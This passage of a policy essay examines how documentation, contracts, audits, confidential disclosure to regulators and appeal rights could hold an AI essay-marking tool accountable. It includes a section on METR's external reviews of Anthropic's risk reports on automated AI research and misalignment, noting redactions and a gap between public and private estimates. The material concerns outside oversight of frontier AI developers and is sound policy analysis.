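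Even accurate, well-enforced disclosures may change nothing. To act on them, buyers have to understand them and have a better product to choose. If every capable model has learned from most of the public web, a buyer who objects to this has no alternative. Companies also have to respond by improving their practices, and they may not. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. OpenAI's statement that some of its data "may be protected by copyright" similarly protects the company without helping any particular author.

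### What contracts can do

The district has no direct authority over the developer, but it can gain some power over the vendor through their contract. For example, the contract could require the tool to agree with teachers on at least 80% of second-language writers' essays in a test each term, and make the vendor pay for re-marking if the tool fails. The district could also write claims from the vendor's model card into the contract, which would make them enforceable.

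Making the vendor liable by contract is a good reply to the claim that documents leave deployers powerless. It would also give the vendor a reason to watch for changes in the developer's model, even if the vendor couldn't prevent them. But a small vendor might not have the money to pay, and a large one might refuse the clause. The pupil also isn't a party to the contract, and a payment from the vendor to the district doesn't correct the pupil's mark.

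The best-documented cases in education suggest that the power to change a result matters more than the amount of published detail. England's exams regulator documented its 2020 grades thoroughly, but they changed only when the government reversed its policy. In Texas, human markers raised thousands of scores without having to explain how the automated engine had produced them.

### What could be added to documents

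Four additions could give someone more knowledge or more power:

| Addition | Must the developer take part? | Do outsiders see secret information? | Can it change the pupil's mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access for auditors | No | Some | No |
| Illinois's independent audits, from 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Depends on what auditors can see | No |
| Confidential disclosure to regulators | Yes, on request | Yes, but only officials | No |
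| A right of appeal to the district | No | No | Yes |

An auditor's access limits what an audit can find. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, which lets auditors send inputs to a model and see its outputs, from "white-box" access to its weights and internal calculations and "outside-the-box" access to things such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access can miss serious problems, and that companies can use technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit leaks when they give auditors more access.

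In the marking case, black-box access would be enough to show that the tool gave second-language writers lower marks than teachers did. An auditor would need outside-the-box access to find out whether the developer had known about the problem and released the model anyway.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These developers would no longer be able to choose whether to be audited. But the law resembles California's and New York's frontier AI laws, so the audits will probably focus on severe risks and are unlikely to cover essay marking.

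### What METR found at Anthropic

Reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal information. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

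METR later got much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company could not publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic would give METR staff access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

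Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold if its progress becomes at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic stated in its public August report that it had not reached this threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before.

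Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that it privately thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. That figure was consistent with the public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but a reader of the statement would hardly have guessed how close the pace was to doubling. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

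The outside check revealed something important that the public document had obscured, but readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

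METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended on them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. Those reviewers saw only the company's internal report.

METR's November assessment only weakly fits Bovens's definition. Bovens allows for voluntary audits and for consequences such as bad publicity, and METR could ask questions and publish a critical judgement. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would bring in a forum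 that Anthropic could not simply refuse.

On 10 November, five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced this, but Cotra notes that Anthropic had already told investors that week that it might "imminently" do so.

A school district could not carry out an assessment on this scale. METR's work took roughly 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, which is many times what the district's own tests would take. But the district has a much narrower question to answer.

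### Telling regulators in confidence

A regulator that receives confidential documents still needs people who can judge them. Shen and colleagues point out that verifying food labels was too costly even for US agencies with many scientists, and that government agencies have few AI experts.

The public also has to trust the regulator's judgement, much as readers have to trust METR's. But in a dispute over one person's case in the EU, the ruling on CK's credit check lets a court or data protection authority examine a claim of trade secrecy. Such a procedure could help a pupil if the missing information would affect the appeal, but most disputes over marks shouldn't need it.

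### Giving pupils a right of appeal

A right of appeal is the only one of the four additions that can correct the pupil's mark, and the panel can decide an appeal without seeing any trade secrets. EU law gives many pupils less than this. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. The GDPR gives rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, but probably neither applies once a teacher has genuinely reviewed the mark.

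The district could create the right itself by giving someone the authority to change marks after a blind re-mark. It should also tell families about the procedure in languages they read.

Appeals help only the pupils who make them. Suppose the tool gives 400 essays by second-language writers too low a mark. If one in 20 of the affected pupils appeals, the panel corrects 20 marks and leaves 380 wrong. The district could reduce this problem by re-marking a random sample of all essays each term, and by re-marking every essay from an affected group when the sample reveals a pattern.
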